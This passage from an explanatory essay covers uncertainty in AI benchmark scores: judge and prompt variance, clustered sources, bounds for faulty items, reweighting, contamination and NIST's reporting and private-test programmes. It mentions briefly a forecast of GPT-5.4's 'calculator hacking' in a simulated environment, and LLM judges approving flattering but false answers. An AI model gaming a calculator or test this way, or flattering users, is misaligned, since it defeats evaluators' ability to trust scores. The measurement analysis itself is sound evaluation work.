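If the firm has no human marks, it can still find out how much the score depends on the judge it happened to choose. It can mark the same replies with several judges and several wordings of the grading instructions, then add the variation to the interval. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls this approach total evaluation error. In simplified form,

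variance of score = item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M + interactions

for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges. The interactions include, for example, a judge that is strict only about certain kinds of question. The usual interval for a test with one judge and one prompt contains only the item variance. Adding items shrinks that term but leaves the prompt and judge terms unchanged.

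Suppose a model scores 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points across judges and 1 point across prompts, and no interactions.

| Design | Usual interval, each side | Full interval, each side | Coverage of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one judge, one prompt | 3.5 points | 5.6 points | 78% |
| 10,000 items, one judge, one prompt | 0.8 points | 4.5 points | 27% |
| 500 items, three judges, five prompts | 3.5 points | 4.3 points | 89% |

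The last design needs 7,500 gradings and gives a more precise result than 10,000 items with a single judge and prompt.

Messing found the same pattern in real data. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Across the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide. In a simulation with LLM judges on Chatbot Arena conversations, the usual interval's coverage dropped to 78% at 2,000 comparisons. Coverage here means how often the interval contained the three judges' average verdict across five prompts, not the human voters' result.

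The published intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they overlap for all but four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. This makes the exact order much less certain, though overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equal.

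Using three prompts and three judges on AILuminate would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments. Adding two more prompts and repeating each run eight times would require 120 times the original number and cut the error by only another 5%. The variance between judges is also hard to estimate from only three. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation between judges could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

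Messing states that the framework addresses reliability (how consistent the measurement is) and not validity, which here includes whether the judges are right. If all three judges approve the same flattering but false answer, the judge variance is zero and the interval stays narrow. Messing's own example is a toxicity benchmark that would give precise but incomplete results because it leaves out coded hate speech.

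Scores also vary with where the questions come from. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from either 100 templates or ten. The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but with ten templates the scores' standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points, and coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Clustered standard errors are the normal remedy, but they work badly with few clusters. A related method, resampling whole templates, reached only 85% coverage with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole projects gave 0% coverage when all the tasks came from one project, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

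Qiu's solution is to estimate the similarity within a source from earlier results and multiply the usual interval by

√(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of problems per source and r the correlation between marks on problems from the same source. With ten problems per template and a correlation of 0.74, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. This restored coverage to at least 93% for the average score on single attempts. It worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

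### Bounds when some items are faulty

An audit may show that certain items are faulty without revealing what the correct marks would have been. The evaluator can then calculate the score twice, once as if the model failed every faulty item and once as if it passed them all.

Suppose an audit finds that 50 of the firm's 500 questions were marked unreliably, and the model got 360 of the other 450 right. With correct marking, its score on all 500 would be between 360/500 and 410/500, or 72% to 82%. Extending each end by its sampling margin gives about 68% to 85%. Adding questions with the same share of unreliable marking would narrow the sampling margins but not the 10-point range.

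If the firm knew that 10% of the questions were faulty but not which ones, the range would be wider. The marks on all the faulty questions could be wrong in the same direction, so with a score of 80%, the true score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, before accounting for sampling error. This is a good reason for auditors to publish a list of faulty questions as well as a count.

Most audits would produce wide bounds. At the average rate Wang and colleagues found, the AI auditor would flag about 128 items on a 500-item test, making the range 26 percentage points wide. If people then confirmed 73% of those, leaving 94 faulty items, the range would shrink to 19 points. The true range could be wider because the audit misses some faults. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the audit's findings exactly matched only 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently.

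A simpler approach is to delete the faulty items, which leaves the firm's model with 360 correct out of 450, or 80%. This gives a single figure with an ordinary interval, but that figure estimates accuracy on all 500 questions only if the deleted ones were about as hard as the rest. That assumption is doubtful when auditors look mainly at tasks models failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

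### Reweighting for a different mix of requests

When users' requests differ from the test questions only in how common each kind is, an evaluator can correct the score with weights:

reweighted score = Σ (share of requests of each kind × accuracy on that kind)

In the firm's earlier example, complete questions made up three quarters of the test but half of customers' messages. Reweighting the score to match the messages lowers it from 80% to 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 65%, or 75%. The interval widens from 3.5 points on each side to 4.6, because the 125 incomplete questions now count for half of the score.

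This correction depends on three conditions. First, the firm must know the mix of its customers' requests. If it knows only that between 40% and 60% are complete, the corrected score could be anywhere from 73% to 77%, before sampling error. Second, the model must be as accurate on incomplete messages from customers as on incomplete test questions. This would be false if customers also made spelling mistakes that made the model less accurate. Third, the test must include every kind of request customers send, because the firm can't weight an accuracy it hasn't measured.

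Qiu's work on SWE-bench Verified illustrates the last assumption. Choosing projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each had, made the average score 3 to 4 points too low. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of that error. But when all 40 tasks had to come from one project, only three of the 12 projects had enough tasks, so no weighting could guarantee an unbiased estimate for the whole benchmark.

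Reweighting would not have corrected the forecast of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking either, because most of its error came from the simulated environment rather than from changes in the conversations.

### Errors that need new data

Memorised answers are hard to correct from the old test, because nobody knows what the model would have scored without them. Writing new questions reveals the difference, but then the old test adds little. Subtracting the measured drop from the old score simply gives the new score:

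old score − (old score − new score) = new score

The evaluator may as well report the new score with its own interval, along with any doubt about whether the new questions are equally hard.

A similar problem arises when an evaluation doesn't measure the outcome of interest. No analysis of SWE-bench's test results could have shown how many patches maintainers would accept, and no number of exam questions could have shown that patients leave out symptoms. Once researchers have measured the outcome for some cases, they can use a score that is easier to collect to improve the estimate for the rest, as prediction-powered inference does with an LLM judge. But the measured cases have to be a fair sample, and METR's three projects may not be one.

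### Reporting rules and withheld tests

Readers can seldom make these corrections themselves, because they need item-level marks and grading details that developers often keep private. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on running and reporting automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides its advice into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary. NIST also notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, and it plans guidance on other types of evaluation.

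NIST has also begun testing models on data that developers cannot see. It announced the program on July 27, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores. The first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. In its road map (2026), NIST promises to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores.

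This should make memorised answers much less likely, but it does not show that a task resembles the work users need or that its answer key is right. The programme is also still small. It launched with results from one model, and NIST will test more only as its capacity allows. NIST warns against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a report of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which requirements the tests enforce but the instructions omit, what steps were taken against leaks, and what uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI,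 for example, advertised a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contained.

Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, a reader could calculate the bounds described above for any model whose task results are public.

Audits take time, though AI has made the first step cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five language models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. In another benchmark, their method found a task that asked for drugs as chemical codes while the grader searched for their names. Several rounds of human review had missed this. Tu and colleagues still want experts to judge the findings, and that review accounts for most of the cost. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro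 spent about 33 minutes per task on average.

Reporting a second score on a cleaner subset also has drawbacks. The subset has fewer items, so its interval is wider, and a developer could advertise whichever score was higher.

Publishing details of each task can also help developers train for the test, which NIST withholds data to prevent. The two approaches are partly compatible, because the operator of a private test could let outside auditors inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the number of faulty items and every model's score with and without them.
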